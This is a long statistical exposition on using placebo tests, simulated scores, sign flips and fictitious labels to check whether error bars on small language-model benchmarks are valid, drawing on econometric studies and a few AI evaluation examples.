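Social scientists use the term "placebo test" more broadly. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) describes it as a repeat of an analysis with a different outcome, treatment or population, chosen so that the effect should be absent. Researchers usually use these tests to look for bias, and less often to check a standard error. In one test of a standard error, Fowler and Hall re-examined Achen and Bartels's claim that shark attacks in 1916 cost Woodrow Wilson votes in the beach counties of New Jersey, which had a P value of 0.01. They repeated the comparison of coastal and inland counties in 593 combinations of state and election year without shark attacks, and found a significant difference in 27% of them. Votes in coastal counties often shift together for reasons unrelated to sharks, but Achen and Bartels had calculated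 their error bar as if counties were independent.

A good placebo analysis, according to Eggers and colleagues, has no real effect to find but keeps whatever might be wrong with the original analysis. For an error bar, an evaluator can do this in two ways. One is to keep the real scores and randomise the label under study, as Bertrand and colleagues did with laws. The other is to keep the real documents, their sizes and their labels, and replace the scores with simulated ones that contain no effect.

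Ferman (2019), in *Assessing Inference Methods*, gives a simple algorithm for the version with simulated scores:

1. Choose a distribution for the noise and draw a new outcome for every observation. Leave the groups, labels and other explanatory variables as they are.
2. Run the planned analysis on the simulated outcomes and record whether it rejects the hypothesis of no effect.
3. Repeat many times. The share of rejections estimates the test's rejection rate under that distribution.

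The simplest choice is independent standard normal noise. The evaluator doesn't need to match the average of the outcome or the scale of the noise to the data, because neither affects the result of most tests in a linear regression.

Ferman applied the placebo test to a comparison of one treated state with 50 controls over 20 periods. When the outcome was pure noise, a 5% test with standard errors clustered by state rejected 78.7% of the time. As with a single scanned document, the lone treated cluster contributes nothing to the estimated variance. The true variance of the difference is proportional to 1 + 1/50, but the estimate includes only the 1/50, so the standard error is about a seventh of its correct size. Ferman lists several published studies of the 2006 Massachusetts health reform that relied on clustered standard errors with a single treated state, a problem that a few lines of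 code would have revealed to the researchers.

This example also shows why a failure on artificial noise is informative even though real outcomes look different. If a method is supposed to work for a range of distributions that includes independent normal noise, its worst rejection rate in that range is at least 78.7%.

Trying to make the noise more realistic can make the test worse. Ferman also tried drawing the treated state's noise from the residuals of treated states and the controls' noise from those of controls. With one treated state, there is no variation among treated states to draw from, so the simulated data repeated the standard error's mistake. The rejection rate was about 5%, as if the standard error were correct. An evaluator with two scanned documents should therefore not estimate the noise in scanned documents from those two alone.

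### Four checks for a benchmark

The same ideas lead to four checks on a benchmark with few documents.

| Check | What stays real | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate scores on the actual documents | Number and size of documents, labels, planned analysis | Too few or very unequal documents, wrong critical value, software errors |
| Flip the sign of each document's difference between two models | Sizes of the differences, correlation within documents | Questions treated as independent, wrong standard error or critical value in a paired comparison |
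| Assign a fictitious property to random documents | Scores on whole documents | Too few documents in one group, correlation within documents ignored |
| Draw a few documents repeatedly from a large pool | Scores, document sizes and their relationship | All of these, and also skewed scores |

### Simulated scores over a range of ρ

Ferman's independent noise can't reveal an error bar that ignores correlation. In his example with one treated state, standard errors that ignored clustering altogether rejected 7.5% of the time on independent noise, but 17.3% when the noise had the correlation over time that he had built into the data. For a benchmark, the simulation therefore needs correlation within documents. The evaluator seldom knows ρ, so it makes sense to try several values. For a single model's score, the steps are:

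1. List the documents with their actual numbers of questions. Set the true accuracy p to a value near the observed score.
2. Choose a value of ρ. For each document, draw an accuracy from a beta distribution with parameters pd and (1 − p)d, where d = 1/ρ − 1. If ρ is zero, give every document the accuracy p.
3. Mark each question right or wrong at random, using its document's accuracy.
4. Calculate the interval exactly as planned for the real data, and record whether it contains p.
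5. Repeat 10,000 times, then move to the next value of ρ.

The rejection rate is the share of intervals that miss p. With 10,000 repetitions, the simulation error is about 0.2 percentage points if the true rate is 5%.

Before relying on the code, the evaluator can run it on a case with a known answer. The next table gives the rejection rates for 8 documents with 25 questions each, calculated for normally distributed scores instead of right-or-wrong ones.

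| ρ | Questions treated as independent | Miller's formula | CV1 with t(7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 11% | 5% |

When documents are equal in size, ρ affects only the method that ignores clusters. The other two methods use only the document averages, whose spread already reflects ρ. When documents differ in size, ρ affects those methods too. On the 12 repositories of SWE-bench Verified, for example, a small increase in ρ gives Django far more influence on the error in the average, so the rejection rate of a clustered test should change with ρ. No standard table covers that combination of document sizes, so the simulation is worth running.

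If an interval fails only for values of ρ far above those measured on similar benchmarks, the evaluator can probably keep it. If it fails across the whole range of ρ, the cause is probably the number or sizes of the documents, and a better estimate of ρ won't help.

To test a comparison between groups, such as scanned and digital documents, the evaluator simulates results with the same true accuracy for every document and keeps the real group labels. Any significant gap between the groups is then a false positive. The evaluator can also make scanned documents more variable than digital ones and measure how much that raises the false positive rate.

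Simulations can also catch plain mistakes. Ferman describes a software setting that miscounts the degrees of freedom, which makes clustered standard errors about 15% too large even with 500 clusters. A 5% test then rejects only about 2.4% of the time. Adding a known effect to the simulation catches a test that never rejects anything. If a simulated gap of 30 points between two groups of a hundred documents still produces a P value near 1, as the bootstrap did in the study of online maths problems, the setup is probably wrong.

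Ferman recommends recording the rejection rate at the 1%, 5% and 10% levels, especially for methods that impose the null hypothesis, which means calculating the standard error as though the true effect were zero. In an application to trade and crime in Brazil, one such method rejected 3.5% of the time at the 5% level, which looks cautious, but 20% of the time at the 10% level. This happens because a standard error calculated this way grows with the estimate, which makes very large t statistics rare.

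If an evaluator calculates the standard error of a paired difference from squared deviations around zero instead of around the observed average, the t statistic for six equal documents can never exceed √6, or about 2.45. A test with normal critical values then never rejects at the 1% level, which requires 2.58. If the differences are normally distributed, the test rejects 3.1% of the time at the 5% level and 9.9% at the 10% level.

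### Flipping the signs of six differences

For a comparison of two models, the evaluator can randomly choose +1 or −1 for each document and multiply all of that document's score differences by it, as in the wild cluster bootstrap. If the models are interchangeable, any significant result is a false positive. The bootstrap uses the flipped data to produce a P value. In a placebo test, the evaluator instead runs the complete planned analysis on each flipped dataset and counts how often the result is significant.

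In the earlier example with six documents, one model led by 12, 8, 6, 5, 3 and −2 points. There are 64 ways to assign signs to these six differences. The t(5) test rejects when the signed differences sum to a value beyond ±31.0, which happens in 4 of the 64 sign patterns. With the normal critical value of 1.96, the limits are ±27.1 and the test rejects in 6 patterns. With Miller's formula, the limits are ±25.7 and it rejects in 10.

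| Method | Flipping the observed differences | Flipping after subtracting the average lead | Exact rate for normal differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV1 with t(5) | 6.3% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| CV1 with 1.96 | 9.4% | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| Miller's formula | 15.6% | 12.5% | 13.4% |

The middle column of rates allows for one model really being better. A real lead makes the differences on most documents larger and more alike, and flipping their signs doesn't undo that. Subtracting the average lead of 5.3 points before flipping leaves only the variation around it. Neither version is exact, because the original differences have the right sizes only if the models are equally good, and subtracting the observed average makes them slightly too small.

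Six documents give only 64 patterns, which come in mirror-image pairs, so the rate can change only in steps of 3.1 points. A rate of 6.3% is therefore no evidence against the t test, and a rate of 3.1% doesn't show that the test is cautious. But in both versions, 1.96 is too small a multiplier for six documents. Ten documents give 1,024 patterns, which reduces the steps to 0.2 points.

Flipping signs can also reveal when a test wrongly treats questions as independent, because all questions on a document change sign together. If each model does better on some documents, the flipped datasets will often show a large lead for one model by chance, and too many of these leads will be significant under a question-level test.

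If the planned test fails this check, an evaluator can instead rank the observed lead among the leads in the flipped datasets and use that rank as a P value. In the example, this gives 0.0625, the same as the restricted bootstrap with ties counted. Bertrand and colleagues suggested using their fictitious laws this way and found that it worked well regardless of the number of states. Fowler and Hall did the same for the shark attacks. In 32% of the comparisons without shark attacks, the estimated effect was larger than the one in New Jersey, so the P value rose from 0.01 to 0.32.

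### A fictitious property of documents

Suppose an evaluator plans to compare two scanned documents with a group of digital ones and wants to know whether to trust the error bar. The eight digital documents in the earlier example scored 90, 85, 80, 75, 75, 70, 65 and 60%. The evaluator can pretend that two of them are scans and test for a gap between those two and the other six. There are 28 ways to choose the two, and none of them includes a real scan.

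CV1 with t(7) rejects in 4 of the 28 cases, or 14%. The rejected pairs are 90 and 85, 90 and 80, 60 and 65, and 60 and 70. In each pair, the two scores are close together but far from the average, so the standard error is small and the gap between the pair and the other scores is large. Using 1.96 instead of the t(7) critical value raises the rejection rate to 21%. The classical two-sample t test rejects in 2 of the 28 cases, or 7%. The 14% for CV1 is close to the 15% in Hansen's simulations with two treated clusters out of ten.

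The fictitious property should apply to the same number of documents as the real one, and to whole documents if the real one does. There also have to be enough ways to assign it. In MacKinnon's example, ten clusters with one treated leave only nine fictitious assignments, too few to learn much from. When there are between a hundred and a few hundred thousand possible assignments, he recommends using all of them instead of a random sample. By that standard, the 28 assignments above are enough to expose a serious fault but not to measure a rejection rate precisely.

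The exercise deliberately left out the two real scans because they could distort the test. If scanning lowers scores, the low scores stay in the data when the evaluator shuffles the labels, and they look like correlation within documents. Ferman derives the size of this distortion for a case that matches a benchmark with many documents of equal size, half of which have the real property. Suppose each document has 25 questions, the property lowers accuracy by 20 points, the variance of a question's score is 0.21 within each half, and the questions are otherwise independent.

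After the evaluator shuffles the labels, the 20-point gap acts as a shared document effect with a variance of 0.2²/4 = 0.01. This produces an apparent ρ of 0.01/0.22 = 0.045 and a design effect of 2.1. A test that treats questions as independent then rejects about 18% of the time, even though it would be valid for these data. Ferman's remedy is to subtract the estimated effect from the scores before shuffling. The evaluator can also use scores that the property can't have affected.

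### Small draws from a large pool

The checks so far rely on the few documents in the benchmark or on an invented distribution. If a larger benchmark of the same kind exists, the evaluator can draw small benchmarks from it, as Qiu did for single scores. For the difference between two models, the steps are:

1. Take the scores of both models on a benchmark with hundreds of documents, such as the 588 passages of DROP.
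2. Subtract the average difference over the whole pool from the difference on every question. The true average difference is now zero.
3. Draw ten documents at random, with all their questions, and run the planned test.
4. Repeat thousands of times and count the rejections.

Drawing ten passages out of 588 reduces the variance by less than 2% compared with an unlimited supply, so the results apply to new passages. With a smaller pool, the evaluator can draw with replacement and treat repeated copies of a document as separate clusters. Bertrand and colleagues did this in a second version of their experiment, drawing whole states from the 50 available before assigning each fictitious law. Tests using the faulty standard errors rejected the null hypothesis 49% of the time, compared with 43.5% when they always used the same 50 states.

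This check makes the fewest assumptions of the four about how the scores are distributed. If a few documents in the pool are much harder than the rest, some draws will miss them, just as a real small benchmark might. But the pool has to resemble the benchmark under study, and you can't learn much about a benchmark of ten long legal contracts from a pool of short encyclopedia passages.

### Twelve classes, four of them treated

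MacKinnon ran both families of placebo test on the experiment with female role models in 12 economics classes. The data cover 627 female students, 130 of them treated, in classes of 12 to 104 students. The effective number of clusters is 8.5 for ρ = 0 and 6.0 for ρ = 1.

For the simulations, MacKinnon kept the real classes and treatment, and used a model in which the treatment had no effect to generate whether each student took another economics course. For the placebo regressions, he kept the students' real choices and randomly reassigned the treatment among the students within each of the four treated classes. The table shows the P values from the real data and the rejection rates of 5% tests, with each rate based on 100,000 repetitions.

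| Method | P value | Simulation, ρ = 0 | Simulation, ρ = 0.25 | Placebo treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring classes | 0.040 | 5.0% | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| CV1 with t(11) | 0.021 | 12.2% | 10.9% | 18.7% |
| CV3 with t(11) | 0.055 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 9.3% |
| Hansen's adjusted jackknife | 0.050 | 4.9% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| Score-adjusted restricted bootstrap (WCR-S) | 0.040 | 6.3% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| Resampling whole classes | 0.102 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

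CV1 rejects too often in every column, so its P value of 0.021 is too small. Resampling whole classes rejects too rarely, so its P value of 0.10 is too large. The restricted bootstrap rejects close to 6% of the time in every column, and Hansen's jackknife rejects close to 5% of the time in two columns and less often in the third. Their P values of 0.040 and 0.050 are the most credible among the methods that allow for clustering. The placebo tests also explain most of the spread in the P values, because the small ones come mainly from methods that reject too often. MacKinnon concludes that the experiment provides modest evidence of an effect.

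### When the two kinds of check disagree

CV3 rejects 4.5% of the time in the simulation with ρ = 0 but 9.3% of the time with the placebo treatment. MacKinnon doesn't explain the gap, but several differences between the two kinds of check could contribute to it.

Unlike a simulation, which draws new outcomes every time, a placebo regression uses one set of real outcomes for all 100,000 repetitions, so its rejection rate depends on the peculiarities of those outcomes. Bertrand and colleagues point out that even a correct test need not reject exactly 5% of the time in such an exercise. For example, the t(5) test is exact for normal differences, but it rejected 6.3% or 3.1% of the time for the particular sizes of the six differences.

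The simulation, however, depends on an invented pattern of noise. As MacKinnon raised ρ from 0 to 0.5, tests using CV3 rejected less and less often. He traced this to the correlation between the size of the estimated effect and its standard error, which grew from about zero to 0.2. When large estimates tend to come with large standard errors, extreme t statistics are rarer. Real outcomes may not have that noise pattern, and a placebo regression doesn't have to assume it.

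The placebo treatment may also differ from the real one. In this experiment, the real treatment went to students who took a class together in 2016, while the placebo went to individual students, whatever year they took the class. If students taught together influence each other, that influence affects the real comparison, but in the placebo version it affects treated and untreated students alike and largely cancels out. The fictitious laws that switched on and off at random have the same weakness.

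A placebo treatment assigned student by student would give a rate near 5% even if students taught together in the same year had correlated outcomes. The 5.2% rate for the method that ignores classes therefore doesn't establish that outcomes within a class are nearly independent. MacKinnon takes it as a sign that they are, and concludes that this method is among the most reliable. The simulation with ρ = 0 can't establish independence either, because it assumes it. It is safer to conclude that the data don't show whether ignoring the classes is justified.

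A real effect left in the outcomes could also be the cause, as in the shuffled labels for scanned documents. MacKinnon tested for this by running the placebo regressions twice, once with the placebo in place of the real treatment and once with both. The results were almost identical in the role-model data, so a leftover effect probably doesn't explain the gap for CV3.

The choice mattered more in MacKinnon's other application, a study of whether having poor classmates made pupils at 17 elite Delhi schools more likely to volunteer for a charity. A test that ignored clustering rejected 4.7% of the time when the placebo replaced the real treatment and 1.5% of the time when he included both. The restricted bootstrap, clustered by school, rejected between 4.9% and 5.2% of the time in all the simulations and placebo regressions he reports, while CV1 rejected between 8% and 10%.

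Finally, shuffling labels can't reproduce a difference in variance between groups. If scores vary more among scanned documents than digital ones, shuffling mixes both kinds of document in each group. A simulation can include any difference in variance that the evaluator considers plausible.

MacKinnon's working rule, which he offers as a conjecture, is to rely on methods that perform well in both kinds of check. The rule is sensible because the two kinds have different weaknesses. To follow it when comparing two models on ten documents, one would simulate scores for several values of ρ and also go through all 1,024 sign patterns.

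### Comparing a system with itself

Researchers who evaluate language models can also run the same system twice, an option economists lack. Any difference between the runs is a false positive if it is read as a difference between systems.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, used this idea to test a method for ranking models. They scored models on multiple-choice benchmarks with 16 versions of the prompt, combining four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options. They ran each version with no solved examples and again with two. Under their method, a model wins only if the interval for the gap in scores excludes zero in the same direction in both settings. For the placebo test, they compared a model with itself, using half of the prompt versions for each side. The rate of false winners was 3.6%, compared with 18.7% for a method that averages the two settings.

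Even with the 18.7%, the error bars may correctly measure the uncertainty from the choice of questions. One half of the prompt versions may be easier for a model than the other half, and with enough questions the test will detect that difference. The error bars treat the prompt versions as fixed, so they don't account for variation between versions. Requiring agreement between two settings makes false winners rarer mainly because a gap has to appear twice.

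Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, compared runs of AI agents on Agent Security Bench, which measures how often attacks on an agent succeed. The runs differed only in Python's hash seed, which affects the order in which a program goes through certain collections. Here, the seed determined whether the attacker's tool appeared first or last in the agent's list of tools. Repeating a run with the same seed gave identical results for all seven agents. Changing the seed altered up to 17% of an agent's results and moved its attack success rate by up to 5 points.

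An ordinary significance test can mistake a 5-point gap between two runs of the same agent for a real difference. The benchmark has 400 cases, so 5 points is a net change of 20 cases, and if at most 17% of the results changed, at most 68 cases did. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, divides the net change by the square root of the number of changed cases, which here gives at least 20/√68 = 2.4. That exceeds 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the test would give a false positive. This pair of runs was the most extreme of several, so it doesn't show how often the test would give false positives, but it does show that the error bar leaves out a source of variation.

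The same problem affects conclusions about defences. For one agent, a defence seemed to lower the attack success rate by 4.5 points with one seed and by 1.8 points with another. Bounite and Iklassov therefore replaced the arbitrary tool order with random orders that the evaluator draws, ran the defended and undefended agents with six orders each, and averaged the results. They tested the gap between the two agents with a randomisation test, which compares the observed gap with the gaps that arise when the labels "defended" and "undefended" are reassigned at random. To check the test's power, they planted an effect of 3 points in the data 2,000 times. The randomisation test detected it every time, while McNemar's test on single runs detected it in 29.5% of cases for the agent most sensitive to the seed.

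These tests concern the exact cases in the benchmark. Agent Security Bench pairs each of its ten scenarios, such as a financial analyst or a medical adviser, with 40 attacker tools. A claim about other scenarios is therefore based on ten clusters of 40 cases, and comparing two runs on the same ten scenarios can't measure how much results would vary with new ones. To test an error bar for that claim, an evaluator could calculate the defence's effect in each scenario, then run the planned analysis on all 1,024 ways of assigning plus or minus signs to the ten effects.

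## What a passed placebo test does and does not show

Suppose that about 5% of those 1,024 sign patterns give a significant result, so the planned error bar passes its placebo test. It is tempting to conclude that the interval for the real data has about 95% coverage. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The placebo data resemble the real data in everything that affects the error bar.
2. A bad error bar would probably have failed.
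3. The shuffling keeps the correlation within documents.
4. Using an interval because it passed doesn't change how often it is wrong.

### A real effect that looks like correlation

Once the evaluator shuffles the labels, a real effect looks like correlation within documents, as in the earlier comparison of scanned and digital documents. Ferman (2026), in *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations*, calculates how often this makes a valid test fail. In his model, half of the groups receive a treatment that raises every outcome by β.

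Suppose the planned test treats individuals as independent. With many groups of m individuals each, its rejection rate in the placebo test approaches

2 × [1 − Φ(1.96 × √(A/B))]

where A = σ² + β²/4 and B = σ² + (m − 1)c + mβ²/4. Here σ² is the variance of an untreated outcome, c is the covariance between two outcomes in the same group, and Φ is the normal distribution function. If c is zero, the test is valid for the real data. But B is larger than A whenever there is an effect, so the placebo rejection rate exceeds 5%.

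Ferman simulated 100 groups of 50 people with no correlation inside groups. The test passed if fewer than 10% of 5,000 fictitious treatments had a significant effect. It passed in 99.5% of samples when there was no real effect and in 0.2% when the effect was 0.3 standard deviations, although it was equally valid in both cases. The formula gives a placebo rejection rate of 17.4% for that effect. It gives the same rate for no effect and a within-group correlation of just 0.022, so this version of the test can't distinguish the two situations.

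Subtracting the estimated effect before shuffling solves the problem when there are many groups. In the same simulations, the test then passed in 99.6% of samples, whether or not there was an effect.

An evaluator who already clusters by document has less reason to worry about false alarms of this kind, because the leftover effect is constant within each document and clustered standard errors allow for that. But the effect can still change the shape of the distribution. Ferman went through every possible assignment in an example with ten individuals, five of them treated. The interval's true coverage was 84.9% regardless of the effect's size. The average coverage in the placebo tests was the same when there was no effect, but a very large effect lowered it to 79.5%, and a moderate one raised it to 88.5%, which made the interval look better than it was.

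Subtracting the estimated effect removes too much when there are few documents. The estimate includes the chance difference between the two sets of documents, so subtracting it gives both sets exactly the same average. If G documents divide equally into two sets, the expected sum of squares between document averages falls from G − 1 to G − 2 times their variance, a reduction of a third for four documents and a fifth for six. The documents then look more alike than they are, which hides some of the correlation that the check should detect.

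### Bad error bars that usually pass

Ferman also simulated groups whose members share a shock. On such data, the test that treats individuals as independent has a true rejection rate of about 18%. With four groups, this faulty test passed the check in 55% of samples without the correction and 67% with it. The table shows how often faulty and valid tests passed the corrected check. Its last two columns apply Bayes' rule to these results, assuming the test is at first equally likely to be valid or faulty.

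| Groups | Valid test passes | Faulty test passes | Chance that the test is valid after a pass | Chance that it is valid after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 67% | 57% | 24% |
| 8 | 86% | 41% | 68% | 20% |
| 16 | 91% | 24% | 79% | 11% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 0.7% | 99% | 0.4% |

A short calculation explains the results for four groups. Two groups can be chosen in six ways, but swapping the labels only reverses the sign of the difference, so there are three distinct comparisons. One is the real split, whose difference is exactly zero after the correction. Each of the other two is significant at about the test's true rejection rate. The faulty test therefore passes about 0.82 × 0.82 = 67% of the time, and the valid one about 0.95 × 0.95 = 90%.

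Much stronger correlation can also escape detection. With 25 questions on each of four documents and a ρ of 0.2, a test that ignores documents rejects a true hypothesis more than 40% of the time. By a similar calculation, it would still pass the placebo test in roughly 30% of samples.

Six documents have 20 balanced splits, or 10 distinct comparisons, so the placebo rejection rate can only be a multiple of 10%. Ten documents have 252 balanced splits, or 126 distinct comparisons. MacKinnon gives 4.5% to 5.5% as an example of the rejection rates an investigator might accept for a 5% test. No result from six documents can fall in that range, and only one result from ten documents can (6 rejections out of 126, or 4.8%). Drawing thousands of random labels doesn't help, because they repeat the same splits. All 126 comparisons also use the same ten document averages, so they carry far less information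 than 126 new samples would.

Ferman points out that the check is least informative where researchers need it most. With many groups, clustered standard errors work well, so it hardly matters whether a simpler test is also valid. The simpler test becomes attractive with four groups, because the clustered test in his simulations then rejected a true hypothesis 30% of the time. However, that clustered test used an uncorrected variance and a multiplier of 1.96. A classical two-sample t test on the four group averages would be exact for these normally distributed data. Its multiplier is 4.30, so its interval would be very wide, but passing a placebo test is not a good reason to use a narrower interval instead.

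Ferman found the same problem in three economic studies. Each relates outcomes in local areas to national shocks in the industries located there, such as competition from imports. Areas with similar industries may have correlated errors even when far apart, and standard errors clustered by state or region ignore that correlation. Ferman ran placebo tests with random industry shocks. He then simulated how often the corrected check would find a placebo rejection rate of at least 10%, which counts as an alarm, if the true rate were about 15%.

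| Study | Industries | Placebo rejection rate, uncorrected | Placebo rejection rate, corrected | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports and US jobs | 395 | 41% | 32% | About 80% |
| Robots and US jobs | 19 | 33% | 26% | 46% |
| Trade and crime in Brazil | 20 | 31% | 1% | 13% |

The error bar in the Brazilian study passes the corrected check easily, but an error bar with a true rejection rate of 15% would also pass 87% of the time. An evaluator can estimate how often a benchmark's placebo test would miss a faulty error bar by simulating scores with a ρ large enough to matter, running the whole test on each simulated dataset, and counting the failures. If failures are rare, a pass on the real data is only weak evidence that the error bar is sound.

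More results on the same documents may not help much. Ferman shows that if a treatment has the same effect on everyone, averaging the check over many pre-treatment periods recovers the true rejection rate, even with few groups. This works if outcomes vary enough from period to period for the average to settle at the right value. For a benchmark, the equivalent of outcomes in earlier periods would be the scores of earlier models. But a document that is hard for one model is often hard for the next, so scores from twenty earlier models are still evidence about only the same ten documents.

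### Shuffles that remove the correlation

Like the fictitious laws that switched on and off at random, a property assigned to individual questions can't reveal correlation within documents. For example, with 8 documents of 25 questions each and a ρ of 0.2, a test that treats questions as independent rejects about 5% of the time if a random half of the questions get the property. If four whole documents get it instead, the same test rejects more than 40% of the time on average.

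Comparing two runs of the same model can hide correlation in another way. If every answer has its own random seed, the true difference between the runs is zero on every document. But two different models can be equally good on average while one is better on legal texts and the other on tables. Suppose the true gap between two such models varies across ten documents with a standard deviation of 15 points. Each document has 25 questions, and the score difference has a variance of 0.3 across questions on the same document. A test that ignores documents would then find an overall difference that doesn't exist about 23% of the time. On two runs of either model, the same test would find a difference only about 5% of the time, so it would pass the placebo test.

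Ferman's analysis of outcomes from before a treatment supports this argument. The treatment has not affected these outcomes, so they are useful for placebo tests, but they can't show whether its effect varies between groups. In one of his simulations, untreated outcomes were independent and only the effect varied between groups. The test that ignored groups had a true rejection rate of 17 to 18%, but a check on untreated outcomes would not reveal this. Effects that vary between areas may also explain the results for the study of robots, where the placebo rejection rate was 26% for the corrected outcomes but about 5% for outcomes from an earlier period.

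Flipping the signs of the real differences between two models avoids this problem because it keeps the variation in the gap across documents. Comparing two runs is still useful for checking whether the error bar covers the randomness of the model's answers.

### Choosing a method because it passed

Researchers often keep a method only if it passes a placebo test, which can distort their results. When the treatment has a real effect, a large estimate makes the uncorrected outcomes look more correlated, so samples with small estimates are more likely to pass. In Ferman's simulation with four groups, independent errors and a true effect of 0.3, the average estimate among samples that passed was 0.17.

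Subtracting the estimated effect first removes this bias if the errors are symmetric. If they are normal, passing the placebo test doesn't change the distribution of the estimate. But the error bar is as bad as before. In the four-group simulation with a shared shock, the faulty test should still reject a true hypothesis in about 18% of the samples that passed the placebo test.

With skewed data, a t test can have a higher error rate among the samples that pass the check than among all samples. Ferman (2019), in *A Simple Way to Assess Inference Methods*, drew samples of 20 observations from a strongly skewed distribution, and a t test rejected a true hypothesis in 15% of them. The check drew new samples from the residuals of each original sample, and the t test passed if it rejected in fewer than 8% of the new samples. It passed in only 22% of the original samples, and in those it rejected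 the true hypothesis 29% of the time. A sample that misses the long tail, like a benchmark that happens to contain no difficult documents, makes a false rejection more likely. Its residuals also look less skewed, so the check is less likely to detect the problem.

Checks that flip the signs of residuals can also depend on the result under study. Ferman simulated a weighted version of the regression on robots with independent normal errors, and clustered standard errors had a true rejection rate of 32%. The sign-flip check gave a median rate of 15%, and its rate tended to be lower when the original t statistic was large. If the documents are of equal size and the paired differences are normal, an evaluator can avoid this dependence by subtracting the average lead before flipping signs. The rejection rate of a clustered test then depends only on the relative sizes of the remaining deviations,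 which are independent of the original t statistic.

More elaborate checks leave more room for selective reporting. In *Assessing Inference Methods*, Ferman considered a setting with 20 treated and 180 untreated states and skewed errors in the treated ones. Clustered standard errors had a true rejection rate of 14% in this setting. He used a neural network to generate placebo data that imitated the residuals. The placebo rejection rate exceeded 10% in 35% of samples with one choice of training settings, and in none with another. A researcher who tried both could report only the more favourable result.

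For this reason, Ferman recommends that researchers always run the simple check with independent standard normal noise. The result doesn't depend on the observed outcomes, so a pass can't favour some samples over others, and there are no settings to adjust. But in the example with skewed errors, this check gave a rejection rate of 7%, half the true rate. Ferman therefore presents it as a minimum that researchers can supplement with other checks.

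An evaluator who simulates benchmark scores can get similar protection by choosing the values of ρ, the accuracy levels and the passing threshold before seeing the results. Setting the simulated accuracy to the observed score is convenient, but then an unusually easy set of documents also affects the check.

Ferman also warns against choosing a method only because its rejection rate is closest to 5%. In a simulation with independent noise and 15 treated and 15 untreated states observed over 20 periods, tests using clustered standard errors rejected 6% of the time, and tests using standard errors that ignored clustering rejected 5% of the time. This criterion would favour the method that ignores correlation over time because the simulated noise had none.

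### Failures and double passes

Most of these objections apply to passes. A failure is usually more informative, even with few documents. In the simulation with four groups, a pass raised the chance that the test was valid from 50% to only 57%, but a failure lowered it to 24%.

Failing a placebo test doesn't prove that the error bar is wrong for the real data. In Ferman's example, which compares 5 treated observations with 100 untreated ones, a 5% test rejected about 13% of the time on normal noise with equal variance. But if the variance were 100 times larger in the untreated group, the rate would be close to 5%, because most of the uncertainty would come from the group with plenty of data. An evaluator who keeps a method after a failure should therefore be able to explain why the real scores are more favourable to it than the simulated ones. Raising the multiplier until the placebo rejection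 rate falls to 5% is risky, because the new multiplier is correct only if the simulated noise has the right distribution.

Following MacKinnon's advice to rely on methods that pass both kinds of check makes a misleading pass less likely. The evaluator can simulate scores for as many new datasets as they want, so the small number of possible splits is no longer a limitation.

But a method can pass both checks if they share a wrong assumption about the clusters. Ferman tested the error bars in one of the Massachusetts health reform studies, which compared 14 counties in that state with 513 counties elsewhere. On independent noise, a 5% test rejected 63% of the time with clustering by state and about 10% of the time with clustering by county. The simulated noise contained no shocks that affect a whole state, so the check couldn't show whether counties were independent, even though clustering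 by county came closer to 5%. A separate test for such shocks indicated that clustering by county was unreliable.

An interval clustered by passage can pass both the simulation and the placebo test even when scores are correlated across passages from the same document. This can happen if the evaluator simulates passages as independent and assigns the fictitious properties passage by passage. To detect the missed correlation, the evaluator needs to include it in the simulation and assign the fictitious property to whole documents.
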